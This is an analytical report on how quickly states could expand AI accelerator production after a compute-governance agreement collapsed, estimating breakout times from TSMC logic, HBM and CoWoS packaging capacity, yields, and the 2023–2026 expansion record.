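# How fast AI chip production could expand if a compute agreement collapsed

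## How an accelerator is made, and what production breakout means

An accelerator is a chip package for training and running AI models. It holds one or more logic dies, which do the calculations, and stacks of fast memory, which supply them with data. The largest AI systems need many thousands of accelerators working together, and only a few firms can make them, so most proposals for an international agreement on dangerous AI would regulate this hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals, whose measures range from inspectors in data centres to caps on chip production.

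Arms-control specialists call a dash past a treaty's limits, open or secret, a breakout. If a compute agreement collapsed, a government that wanted far more accelerators could attempt two kinds. In a stockpile breakout, it would use accelerators that already existed when the agreement collapsed, whether in an inspected data centre or a hidden warehouse. In a production breakout, it would depend on accelerators that factories made afterwards. The notes to one draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), give the main reason to worry about production. Chip plants can keep producing for many years, so a country could join, build up a supply chain as a member, and then withdraw.

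Breakout time runs from a government's decision to pursue a forbidden computing goal to the moment it reaches that goal. Such goals are usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 accelerator. Warning time ends at the same moment but starts with the first sign that other states can detect. If a government decides in January, foreign intelligence notices unusual equipment orders in April and the government reaches its goal in December, the breakout time is eleven months and the warning time is eight. Warning time can also be longer than breakout time if other states can detect preparations before the government decides. An agreement can try to lengthen both with a stock cap, which limits how many accelerators a state may hold, or with a production cap, which limits how many it may make in a year or the factories and equipment it may use to make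 them.

### From blank wafer to server

Nvidia's Rubin is a good example of how an accelerator is made, since Nvidia began shipping Rubin systems in volume in the third quarter of 2026. According to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*, each Rubin has two logic dies of around 800 mm², about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Wccftech reports that the dies are surrounded by eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) totaling 288 GB.

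The logic dies start as a blank silicon disc, 300 mm across. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, builds transistors and wiring on it in layers, depositing material, printing a pattern and etching away what the pattern leaves exposed. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes, print the finest layers. The cycle time, from blank disc to finished wafer, is about three to four months for a leading-edge process, according to an industry rule of thumb, though TSMC's figure for Rubin could differ.

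While the logic is being made, memory makers produce the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They fabricate wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, but with vertical metal connections through the silicon, and then stack the dies. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes stacks of eight or twelve DRAM layers on a base die. HBM takes longer to make than the logic, so a producer starting from nothing should begin with the memory. TrendForce (March 2024), a Taiwanese market-research firm, put the HBM production cycle at over two quarters from wafer start to final packaging, 1.5 to 2 months longer than for DDR5, the current standard DRAM.

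Advanced packaging joins the logic and memory. TSMC's process, CoWoS, places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with wiring dense enough for them to work as one chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the technical notes to a dataset on chip components, allows one to four weeks for testing the logic wafer and cutting it up, then about eight weeks for CoWoS, final assembly and testing. Foxconn and other contract manufacturers then build the accelerators into servers with processors, networking and cooling. Epoch's timings don't cover server assembly, so the two to four weeks for it in the table below are an assumption.

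| Stage | Time | Main firms |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafer fabrication | 3–4 months (rule of thumb) | TSMC; Samsung and Intel well behind |
| DRAM fabrication and stacking, in parallel with logic | Over 6 months | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Testing and cutting logic wafers | 1–4 weeks | TSMC and its contractors |
| CoWoS packaging, final assembly and test | About 8 weeks | TSMC; some work at SPIL and Amkor |
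| Server assembly | 2–4 weeks (assumed) | Foxconn and other contract manufacturers |

Memory production determines the total time, because 26 weeks for HBM, eight for packaging and two for the server add up to 36 weeks, or a little over eight months. TrendForce's "final packaging" may already include joining the memory to the logic, which would cut the total to about 28 weeks. A state with stockpiled HBM would have to wait only for the logic, and could have working servers in about 24 weeks at the fast end of each range. Buyers have stockpiled HBM before. Epoch cites an estimate that Samsung exported around seven million stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before American export controls took effect.

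Half-finished chips make the two kinds of breakout harder to distinguish. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held $8.8 billion of work in process, as much as it held in finished goods. Epoch estimates that roughly 70 percent of the unfinished accelerators had already entered packaging. These count as production under the definitions above, but whoever controlled the packaging lines could complete most of them within about two months.

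Few, if any, governments could run this whole chain alone. Epoch puts TSMC's share of the world's 5 nm-and-below capacity at about 90 percent. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of supply-chain chokepoints, reports that TSMC has roughly the same share of advanced packaging and that the top HBM maker has about 57 percent of the HBM market. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calls the chain "highly inelastic", meaning that output responds slowly even when buyers offer very high prices. The speed of the response depends on which part of the chain has to grow.

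### What 10,000 wafers yield

Manufacturers measure plant capacity in wafers per month, but a logic wafer, a DRAM wafer and a CoWoS wafer are each enough for a different number of accelerators.

For logic the conversion is geometry. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies of area A on a disc of usable radius r is

πr²/A − 2πr/√(2A)

The first term is the disc's area divided by the die's area, and the second subtracts the partial dies at the edge. Epoch excludes a 3 mm rim, so r is 147 mm. With A at 800 mm², the result is about 62 dies, or 31 pairs.

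A CoWoS wafer holds far fewer packages, because each one has to fit the memory too. Epoch allots 11 × 11 mm to each HBM stack, so two logic dies and eight stacks cover about 2,570 mm² before any margin. The same formula gives 13 or 14 packages per wafer. Fourteen is a fair working figure, though careful layout might fit 16. Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, provides a rough check because it has the same layout of two large dies and eight stacks, as TechInsights' teardown *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) found. Epoch estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, and its cost study of the B200 assumes shipments of 4.5 to 5.0 million Blackwell units. Dividing shipments by wafers gives 12 or 13 units per wafer, though some of the wafers went to older chips.

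Yield is the share of dies or packages that work, and failures greatly reduce output. Epoch estimates the B200's die yield at 40 to 70 percent, most likely 60, and its packaging yield at 65 to 95 percent. When a package fails, its logic dies and memory are lost too. Yields on Rubin's newer process may be higher or lower. The example below uses Epoch's 60 percent for die yield and assumes 90 percent for packaging.

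| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on 10,000 logic wafers | 10,000 × 62 | 620,000 |
| Working dies | × 60% | 372,000 |
| Pairs ready for packaging | ÷ 2 | 186,000 |
| HBM stacks needed | 186,000 × 8 | 1.49 million |
| CoWoS wafers needed | 186,000 ÷ 14 | 13,300 |
| Working accelerators | 186,000 × 90% | 167,000 |

The result is 81,000 accelerators if both yields are at the bottom of their ranges, and 206,000 if both are at the top. Ten thousand wafers is a small quantity for TSMC. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) relays a press report that the firm could reach 180,000 wafers a month on its 3 nm process early in the fourth quarter of 2026. At that rate, 10,000 wafers is less than two days of production.

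*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that TSMC could make about 0.7 million extra Rubins if it switched about 109,000 phone wafers to accelerators. That is about six per wafer, compared with the nearly 17 estimated here. The paper does not show the calculation. Its figure may include the processors and network chips that a Rubin system also needs from the same 3 nm lines, or it may assume poor early yields. Die size supports the higher number for the accelerator alone. For complete systems of Nvidia's current design, that number is probably too high, and 10,000 wafers might support only about 64,000 accelerators.

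### The scarcest stage

An accelerator missing one memory stack is useless, so the stage with the least capacity sets the output of the whole chain:

accelerators = packaging yield × the smallest of (working logic dies ÷ 2, HBM stacks ÷ 8, CoWoS wafers × 14)

Epoch's estimates for the last quarter of 2025 show how much capacity can differ between stages of production. If the world's entire output had gone to Rubins, the roughly 445,000 wafers from 3 nm plants that quarter would have yielded about 2.8 million pairs of working dies a month. TSMC's packaging lines, at about 66,000 CoWoS wafers a month, could have packaged 920,000 of those pairs. The HBM market was worth $11.2 billion that quarter, which at $15 per gigabyte would have bought memory for about 860,000 accelerators a month. These last two figures are too close to tell with any confidence whether memory or packaging was the tighter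 limit. There was enough logic for about three times as many accelerators as either could support, so another 3 nm plant would not have increased output.

The main bottleneck in chip production shifts as firms invest. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used 98 to 99 percent of CoWoS supply around the turn of 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging quickly, and by the end of that year the pressure had shifted to HBM, where the same four firms used 97 percent of supply. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expected advanced logic to tighten next, as Rubin and its rivals moved to 3 nm. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues already ranked 3 nm wafers among the biggest constraints and described packaging as easing. But in a mid-2026 commentary, *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, TechSoda identified HBM as the bottleneck.

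These all describe a market in which accelerator firms bid against phone makers for the same logic wafers. A government in a hurry could requisition those wafers if the plants were on its territory. It could divert less HBM and CoWoS capacity, because AI firms already take nearly all of the HBM and most of the CoWoS, so these look like the harder limits on a breakout. It could also requisition ordinary DRAM lines to make HBM, but HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM.

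### Four ways to raise output

The quickest way to increase accelerator output is to switch production lines that are already running from other products to accelerators. The tools, staff and materials are in place, so the delay is little more than the time chips take to go through the production chain once. This works only with a finished design that the plant already knows how to make. Negele's *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* describes the many steps between a new design's release to the factory and mass production. A state that uses an existing accelerator design skips those steps.

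Restarting idle lines comes next. The time this takes depends on how completely the line has stopped. A line that has fully shut down needs its staff back and its tools requalified, while a plant that is only underused can return to full output more easily. TSMC's Fab 15B, which makes 5 to 7 nm chips, ran at about 70 percent of capacity for a long time, according to the newsletter Global Semi Research, then climbed rapidly from the end of 2025 to full load, at 4,500 to 5,000 wafers a day.

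Adding tools to an existing building is slower. TSMC is also fitting 3 nm equipment into part of Fab 15B, and aims to gain 25,000 wafers a month within a year by using the existing workforce and cleanroom. A cleanroom is the filtered hall that holds chipmaking tools, and most firms have little spare cleanroom space. Chiam and colleagues say TSMC cannot just add more 3 nm capacity because it lacks cleanroom space, and they expect it to fall short of demand for two years. Less advanced parts of the supply chain can take as long to expand. Kinsus, a Taiwanese firm that makes the substrates on which finished packages sit, will expand at an existing campus under an agreement that NVIDIA announced in November 2026. First production is due in the second half of 2027 and the full addition in the third quarter of 2028.

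Building new plants is the slowest way to expand production, and even a finished building takes a long time to begin output. TrendForce reports that TSMC has finished constructing its second Arizona plant, which will start 3 nm mass production only in the second half of 2027. A second plant at Kumamoto in Japan should follow in 2028. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a plant for frontier AI chips is too large and complex for a state to build in secret today, and probably will be for some years.

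## How TSMC's packaging lines grew from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months technology firms wanted more accelerators than TSMC could package. No government has tried to raise accelerator output in an emergency, so this surge in commercial demand is the best evidence of how fast supply can grow when buyers will pay almost any price. The capacity of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process, is a good measure of that growth because it is used almost exclusively for accelerators.

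### Capacity year by year

TSMC doesn't disclose how many CoWoS wafers it can process. It announces growth rates, and analysts and the Taiwanese trade press estimate the wafer counts, often citing unnamed suppliers or investors. Epoch AI has compiled year-end estimates for 2023 to 2025. For 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) relays a forecast from institutional investors. The 2027 figure is market talk that Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) reported in July. The 2028 figure is a plan that AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) attributes to TSMC, based on a Taiwanese news report.

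| End of year | TSMC's CoWoS wafers per month | Growth over the year, from midpoints | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – | Analysts' estimate of actual capacity |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× | Analysts' estimate of actual capacity |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× | Analysts' estimate of actual capacity |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | 1.9× | Forecast, June 2026 |
| 2027 | 200,000 or more | 1.5× | Rumour, July 2026 |
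| 2028 | 260,000 | 1.3× | Reported plan, September 2026 |

Forecasts for the end of 2026 differ. Epoch's compilation gives a lower range of 90,000 to 110,000. The higher range is probably more accurate, since AsiaAI.FYI's September estimate was 130,000.

If capacity grows from C₀ to C₁ in T months, then

doubling time = T × ln 2 ÷ ln(C₁/C₀)

TSMC's packaging lines grew from 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 at the end of 2025, doubling every 10.6 months on average. Given the uncertainty in the estimates, the doubling time could be anywhere from 9.5 to 12 months. Adding a third year, with 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, raises the central estimate to 11.4 months, or 12.9 months with Epoch's lower forecast.

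TSMC's packaging capacity grew fastest in percentage terms in 2024, when it doubled in under nine months. At the 2025 rate, doubling took about 13 months. The monthly capacity added each year still rose, from about 23,000 wafers in 2024 to 32,500 in 2025 and, if the forecast is right, 60,000 in 2026.

TSMC's own statements are fairly consistent with the figures above. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*, the company forecast at its May 2026 technology symposium that CoWoS would grow more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. That is a doubling time of about 14 months, which is longer than the figures above because the period includes slower years at both ends. Growth of 80 percent a year to 200,000 wafers in 2027 implies about 10,600 in 2022, which is plausible given the 13,000 to 16,000 in 2023.

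TSMC's earlier targets were low. TrendForce's *TSMC More Ambitious on CoWoS Capacity Expansion, Targeting 60% CAGR by 2026* (2024) describes a plan to more than quadruple 2023 capacity by the end of 2026. Four times the 2023 estimates is roughly 52,000 to 64,000 wafers a month, which TSMC passed about a year early. In October 2024, as TechSpot reported, TSMC told investors that capacity would double in 2024 and again in 2025, which was close to what happened.

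Analysts' forecasts were less accurate. TechSpot also cited a supply-chain report that predicted about 80,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 140,000 to 150,000 in 2026. Two months later, in December, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) cited forecasts of 70,000 and 90,000 for the same years. The December forecast was more accurate for 2025, but the earlier one now looks closer for 2026. A foreign government that relied on the December forecast would have underestimated TSMC's 2026 capacity by about 30 percent.

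### Accelerators sold, in chips and in computing power

Wafer capacity is an imperfect guide to computing power, because each new generation of accelerator takes up more of a wafer and does more work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* accounts for this by converting chip sales into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number sold. Google's TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

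The table below adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. Epoch's estimate for the last quarter of 2025 is incomplete, so that quarter's total of about 4.5 million H100-equivalents comes from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

| Year | Accelerators sold | H100-equivalents sold | Running total of H100-equivalents since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.3 million (Nvidia and Google only) | 1.3 million | 1.6 million |
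| 2024 | 8.5 million | 5.3 million | 6.9 million |
| 2025 | 7.7 million in the first nine months | 14.2 million | 21 million |

These totals agree with a separate statement by Epoch AI that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 and that new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. They are still rough, since most of Epoch's ranges for individual chips span a factor of about two. The database also counts chips on delivery, which may be before they are installed, and doesn't subtract retired chips.

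Between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, sales rose only 20 percent in number of chips, from about 2.3 million to 2.7 million. In H100-equivalents, they grew 2.9-fold, from 1.4 million to 3.9 million. Much of the difference is due to Nvidia's switch from the H100 and its relatives to Blackwell chips such as the B200, which counts as about 2.5 H100s.

CoWoS capacity roughly doubled over those twelve months. The rest of the increase, a factor of about 1.4, must have come mainly from more computing power per packaging wafer. A government that kept an existing design to save time would get the growth in wafers but not the gains that commercial buyers get from each new design.

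The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to the latest estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, from October 2026. An older Epoch estimate of seven months included 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold as Nvidia's H100 reached the market. Growth may have slowed further since, but Epoch doesn't find the slowdown statistically significant. It may only be a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

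Other suppliers were still growing very quickly in 2026. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter, 65 percent more than in the quarter before. The total computing power of the TPUs it shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

If worldwide sales in 2026 were 2.5 times those of 2025, they would come to about 35 million H100-equivalents and bring the running total to about 56 million. This is an extrapolation, but at that growth rate one year's sales would exceed all earlier sales combined and would make up about 60 percent of the computing power ever sold.

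H100-equivalents also leave out memory and the links between chips. Epoch's newer index of how well hardware runs AI agents accounts for both. By that index, capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. A limit written in H100-equivalents could therefore miss a good part of what a state gained from newer accelerators.

### Where the new lines came from

Most of the growth up to the end of 2025 came from TSMC's existing packaging sites and from buildings already under way. In December 2024 a new hall at Zhunan, in northern Taiwan, had just received its occupancy permit, and another at Taichung was due to open in the first half of 2025. TSMC has also reassigned lines. TMTPost's *TSMC to Raise CoWoS Capacity Targets for 2026–2027* (2026) reports that the company decided in January to convert a line at Chiayi, in the south, to CoWoS. TSMC had planned to use the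 line for SoIC, which stacks dies directly on top of one another.

The best-documented addition is AP8, a plant in the Southern Taiwan Science Park. TSMC bought it from Innolux, a display panel maker that had already closed its production line there. TrendForce's *TSMC Acquires Innolux's Plant in Southern Taiwan to Expand Advanced Packaging Capacity* (2024) gives the price as NT$17.14 billion, about half a billion US dollars, for a building of more than 96,000 square metres.

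TSMC had good reasons to buy a factory rather than build one. Construction at its first Chiayi plant had stopped after workers found possible archaeological remains, TrendForce reported at the time. Buying also avoided the long environmental assessment that a new factory requires, according to Digital Watch's *TSMC secures key facility for AI server demand*.

| Date | Step at AP8 | Months since purchase |
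|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2024 | TSMC signs the contract | 0 |
| April 2025 | Tool installation due to start | 8 |
| End of 2025 | Tool installation due to finish; small-scale production due | 16 |
| June 2026 | Plant in operation | 22 or fewer |
| Late 2026 | Forecast of more than 40,000 wafers a month | About 27 |

The installation dates come from TweakTown's *TSMC to begin equipment move-in at its biggest CoWoS packaging plant*, and the last two rows come from Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. If TSMC kept to its schedule, AP8 went from purchase to first output in about 16 months and approached full scale about a year later. The time from decision to output was somewhat longer, because TSMC must have decided to buy the plant before it signed the contract.

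Conversion may not have saved as much time as this suggests. TSMC began building at Chiayi in May 2024, and Tom's Hardware lists that site as also operating by June 2026, about two years later, despite the archaeology. Conversion probably helped more by letting TSMC equip two large sites at once. AP8's 40,000 wafers a month would be about two-thirds of the capacity TSMC expected to add in 2026, and in January the company decided to add a second plant there.

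TSMC also sped up construction overall. In 2025 and 2026, it built or converted nine plant phases (sections of a large site) a year, up from an average of four before. The nine include logic plants as well as packaging.

Other companies were the last source of capacity. TrendForce estimated in its June report that outside packaging firms would add capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, bringing the industry total close to 200,000. By September, according to AsiaAI.FYI, Nvidia and large cloud companies were turning to Amkor, an American packaging firm, and UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker. Adding outside capacity to TSMC's may overstate the total, though, because a firm that only finishes packages TSMC has started can't produce accelerators on its own.

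Packaging capacity outside TSMC's own plants still complicates a production cap, because inspectors who watched only those plants in 2026 could have missed more than a quarter of the industry's total.

### What limited the pace

TSMC's packaging capacity grew ninefold in three years but still fell short of demand. The shortage eased during 2025, and HBM became the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that the share of CoWoS supply going to the four largest American accelerator designers fell to 80 to 85 percent. But packaging was tight again in 2026. In June, TrendForce put the shortfall at about 20 percent of demand and relayed a forecast that it would halve by the end of the year. In July, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, was calling capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). It was still short in September, according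 to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026).

Equipment limited TSMC's packaging growth more than money did. The company has spent nearly $240 billion on expansion over the past decade, and AP8's purchase price was a tiny fraction of that. But in July 2026 Chen put the wait for packaging tools at seven to nine months or more, and AP8 alone needed about 2,000 machines. Some suppliers, such as GPTC and Scientech, specialize in machines that clean and etch wafers in liquid chemicals.

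These waits limit how quickly a government could expand packaging if it had no tools in reserve. Suppose it ordered tools on the first day, received the first ones after seven months and took another month to get them working. Packaging and testing would take another eight weeks, so the first extra accelerators would appear after about ten months, which is longer than a complete production run on existing lines.

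TSMC's caution about future demand probably slowed expansion too. Packaging lines have few uses outside AI, so a company that builds too many could be left with idle ones. In 2023 TSMC planned to more than double capacity by the end of 2024. It expanded its plans in May 2024 and again in January 2026. As late as July 2026, equipment makers were still waiting for it to decide how to divide its orders, and some feared this would make deliveries late. This suggests that some of the delay came from commercial judgement, though it doesn't prove that TSMC could have gone much faster, since tool makers would have had to expand as well. A government might be willing to build capacity that it never used.

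Yield seems to have limited production less by 2026. TrendForce's report on the May symposium gives a yield of 98 percent for TSMC's largest package in mass production, which has 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. At that yield, 10,000 logic wafers would be enough for about 182,000 Rubins, compared with 167,000 at 90 percent. Yield could become a problem again, since TSMC plans a package two and a half times as large for 2028, with room for 20 HBM stacks.

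There is less evidence on substrates. Kinsus's slow expansion shows that substrate capacity can take as long to add as CoWoS lines, but it doesn't show how much substrates limited output before 2026.

### How a breakout might differ

A government could remove some of the delays TSMC faced by waiving environmental assessments, taking over empty factories without negotiating and ordering every tool at once. It could also put other chipmakers' engineers on the work. Experience also helps. TSMC says it now moves a new version of CoWoS from development into volume production 30 percent faster than it did earlier generations, and that AI has cut the time needed to validate new tools and reach high-volume production by more than 20 percent.

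After a long production cap, though, a government would start from a worse position than TSMC did. TSMC had working lines, trained staff and suppliers with other customers to keep them in business. During ten years of very low production, engineers could leave for other work and some specialist tool makers could go out of business. TSMC could also buy equipment, memory and substrates from anyone who made them, while a state that had just broken an international agreement might face an embargo on all three.

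Even if packaging capacity grew as fast as TSMC's did in 2024, existing lines would also package more accelerators than new ones in the first year. Suppose a cap had held a state's lines at 15,000 wafers a month, about TSMC's level at the end of 2023, and the state had plenty of logic and memory. At 14 Rubins per wafer and 90 percent yield, those lines could package about 2.3 million accelerators in a year without expansion. Growth at TSMC's 2024 rate, starting on the first day, would add about 1.7 million.

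But TSMC had announced its expansion in 2023, so it had probably ordered many of the tools it installed in 2024 before that year began. If our imaginary state waited eight months for its first tools and then expanded at TSMC's pace, its new lines would add fewer than 200,000 accelerators by the end of the first year. A cap on working capacity would therefore do the most to limit the first year's output, provided the state had no tools in storage or already on order.

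## Moving leading-edge wafers from phones to accelerators

A production cap could keep CoWoS packaging capacity low because few products besides accelerators need it. Logic plants are harder to limit because phone and PC makers would keep buying 3 and 5 nm wafers even if accelerator production stopped, so the plants would keep their staff, tools and suppliers. A government with those plants on its territory could start making accelerator dies without building anything new.

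### Why phone chips and accelerators can share a line

A lithography machine prints whatever pattern is on the mask, a plate that carries the design of one layer of a chip. Most other tools deposit, etch or clean material across the wafer and do much the same job for any product. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by an American think tank, reports that the variants of TSMC's 5 nm process all run on the same core tools and differ in settings such as the temperature and pressure at each step. Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, uses a variant called 4N, and Blackwell uses another called 4NP. TSMC's Arizona site makes Apple chips on one variant and Blackwells on another.

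Phones and AI accelerators are likely to keep using the same leading-edge processes. TSMC's 2025 annual report describes A14, a process due in 2028, as optimized for phones, high-performance computing and AI.

Moving a line from 5 nm to 3 nm takes longer. Tom's Hardware reports that 3 nm production reuses 85 to 90 percent of the 5 nm tools. TSMC has to install the rest, and it has allowed about a year for this at Fab 15B. A government that wanted chips quickly would do better to leave each line on its current process and make Blackwells on 5 nm and Rubins on 3 nm.

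### What has to change

A leading-edge chip design needs dozens of masks. Accelerators already in production have theirs, though TSMC might need more copies to make them on extra lines. Each design also needs its own test program and a probe card, a fixture whose needles touch the contacts on the die. Existing accelerators have both, but a large increase in production would require more cards and more testing machines.

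Yield changes too, because a defect that ruins one small phone chip can ruin a whole accelerator die. The simplest model assumes that defects land at random:

yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Epoch AI's 60 percent yield for an 800 mm² Blackwell die implies a D of about 0.064. At that defect rate, 94 percent of 100 mm² phone chips would work. One wafer could provide about 575 working phone chips or 37 working accelerator dies, enough for 18 Rubins or Blackwells. The true defect rate is probably higher, since Nvidia can sell dies with some faulty sections switched off.

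A line with good yields on phone chips might therefore have poor yields on accelerators at first. If D were 0.15, 86 percent of phone chips would work, but only 30 percent of accelerator dies would. Engineers would have to find and remove sources of defects that phone makers could tolerate.

TSMC doesn't publish how long each of these changes takes. For a design already in production, the best evidence is the H200, which Nvidia could reportedly start making again within three months. A new design takes much longer, even after the design work is finished. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the company had sent its finished Rubin designs to TSMC, and Rubin systems shipped in volume about a year later. New masks take only weeks, by a common rule of thumb. Much of the rest of the year goes to testing the first chips, correcting faults and raising yield.

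TSMC has also made it easier to move a product between plants. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's largest sites now use standard recipes and tool configurations, which should reduce the work of requalifying a chip at a new location. Contracts are also flexible, since customers reserve leading-edge capacity two or three years ahead but choose which products to make with it much later, according to IFP.

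### How the split moved from 2023 to 2026

TSMC reports its revenue by type of product and by process, but doesn't combine the two. The table uses its published results.

| Period | High-performance computing | Smartphones | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 43% | 38% | 33% | 6% |
| 2024 | 51% | 35% | 34% | 18% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 57% | 30% | 37% | 23% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 66% | 22% | 33% | 30% |

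The 2025 product shares are from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results*, which warns that TSMC's high-performance computing category is broad. It includes PC and server processors as well as accelerators. The last row is from TSMC (2026).

Phones' share of TSMC's revenue fell by almost half between 2023 and the second quarter of 2026, mainly because its other revenue grew faster. Revenue from phone chips rose over the same period, from about $6.6 billion a quarter to about $8.8 billion. Higher prices account for some of this increase, but accelerators don't seem to have pushed phone makers out of TSMC's plants.

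In 2025, Blackwell and AMD's MI300 accelerators used TSMC's 5 nm family, while Apple and MediaTek used 3 nm, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. Accelerators began competing with phones for 3 nm wafers in 2026, when Rubin and its rivals moved to that process. IFP cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI will take about 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027.

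TSMC's 3 nm capacity was about 60,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, when Apple was almost the only customer for it. Capacity is forecast to reach 180,000 wafers a month in late 2026. If AI chips took 60 percent of that, 72,000 would be left for phones, PCs and everything else. If AI's share rose to 86 percent and capacity stayed the same, only about 25,000 would be left. In response to demand, TSMC is already moving to AI chips much of the capacity that a government might order it to move in an emergency.

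Some phone chips are also likely to move to 2 nm, which accounted for 8 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (黃, *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*, Taiwanese news report, 2026). A government would have to redesign the Rubin chip to make it on those wafers.

There is no comparable estimate for AI's share of 5 nm wafers. TSMC forecasts that demand for accelerator wafers on all processes will grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, according to TrendForce. Tom's Hardware reports that combined 3 and 5 nm capacity is growing 25 percent a year, which would be about 2.4-fold growth over the same period. Accelerators' share of leading-edge wafers must have risen steeply, though by less than comparing these two figures would suggest, because many accelerators in 2022 still used 7 nm.

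### If every leading-edge wafer went to accelerators

Estimating an upper bound on a surge requires the number of 5 nm wafers TSMC makes, which it doesn't disclose. In the third quarter of 2026, its 5 nm revenue was about 85 percent of its 3 nm revenue. If a 5 nm wafer sells for about 15 percent less than a 3 nm wafer, as this estimate assumes, TSMC makes about the same number of each. That would be 180,000 a month on each process, or 4.3 million wafers a year in total.

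Those wafers would provide the logic for 72 million Rubins and Blackwells a year, assuming 62 dies per wafer, 60 percent die yield and 90 percent packaging yield. Chiam and colleagues' estimate implies six accelerators per wafer, which would make the total 28 million. Their estimate may allow for the other chips in a system.

| Stage | Accelerators it could support in a year |
|---|---|
| All 3 and 5 nm logic, accelerator dies only | 72 million |
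| All 3 and 5 nm logic, at six per wafer | 28 million |
| TSMC's CoWoS lines, at 130,000 wafers a month | 20 million |
| HBM, at the rate of late 2025 | 9 million |

The lower logic figure is probably more accurate. If each wafer supported 17 accelerators, AI's 60 percent share of 3 nm output would support about 22 million accelerators a year, more than twice what the HBM could supply. Accelerator firms would have little reason to pay for so much surplus logic. At six per wafer, the same share supports about 8 million, which is close to the HBM figure and helps explain how firms can be short of both logic and HBM.

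There would be enough HBM for only about a third of the accelerators in the lower logic estimate and an eighth of those in the higher one. Packaging could handle about 70 percent of the lower estimate and 27 percent of the higher. HBM output has grown since late 2025, but it would have to triple to match even the lower estimate. Until it grows further, switching phone wafers to accelerators would add little to total accelerator output.

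These are annual rates for lines already running at full output. A government would get less in the first year after a switch, because the first new accelerators would take about 24 weeks to reach working servers even if the government had HBM in stock.

### Nvidia's H200 in 2026

The H200 is the best recent example of a chipmaker changing products on short notice. By late 2025 it was an old design, and IFP counts only 23,000 sales of H100s and H200s in the last quarter of that year, down from a peak of 791,000. In December, President Trump said he would allow H200 exports to China. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order as China demand jumps* (2025), Chinese firms ordered more than 2 million for 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Nvidia asked TSMC to make more, and one source expected work to start in the second quarter.

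Production seems to have risen sooner than that. In early January Huang said H200s were already "flowing through the line". The Sunday Guardian's *Nvidia H200 chip parts suppliers halt output after China blocks shipments* (2026) reports that some parts suppliers had paused work by 16 January because Chinese customs officials were blocking shipments. On 5 March the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved its TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin, the system built around the Rubin accelerator. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts H200 Production on China Uncertainty* (2026) cites the newspaper's figure of about 250,000 H200s made by then, and adds that Nvidia could reallocate or expand capacity for the chip within about three months.

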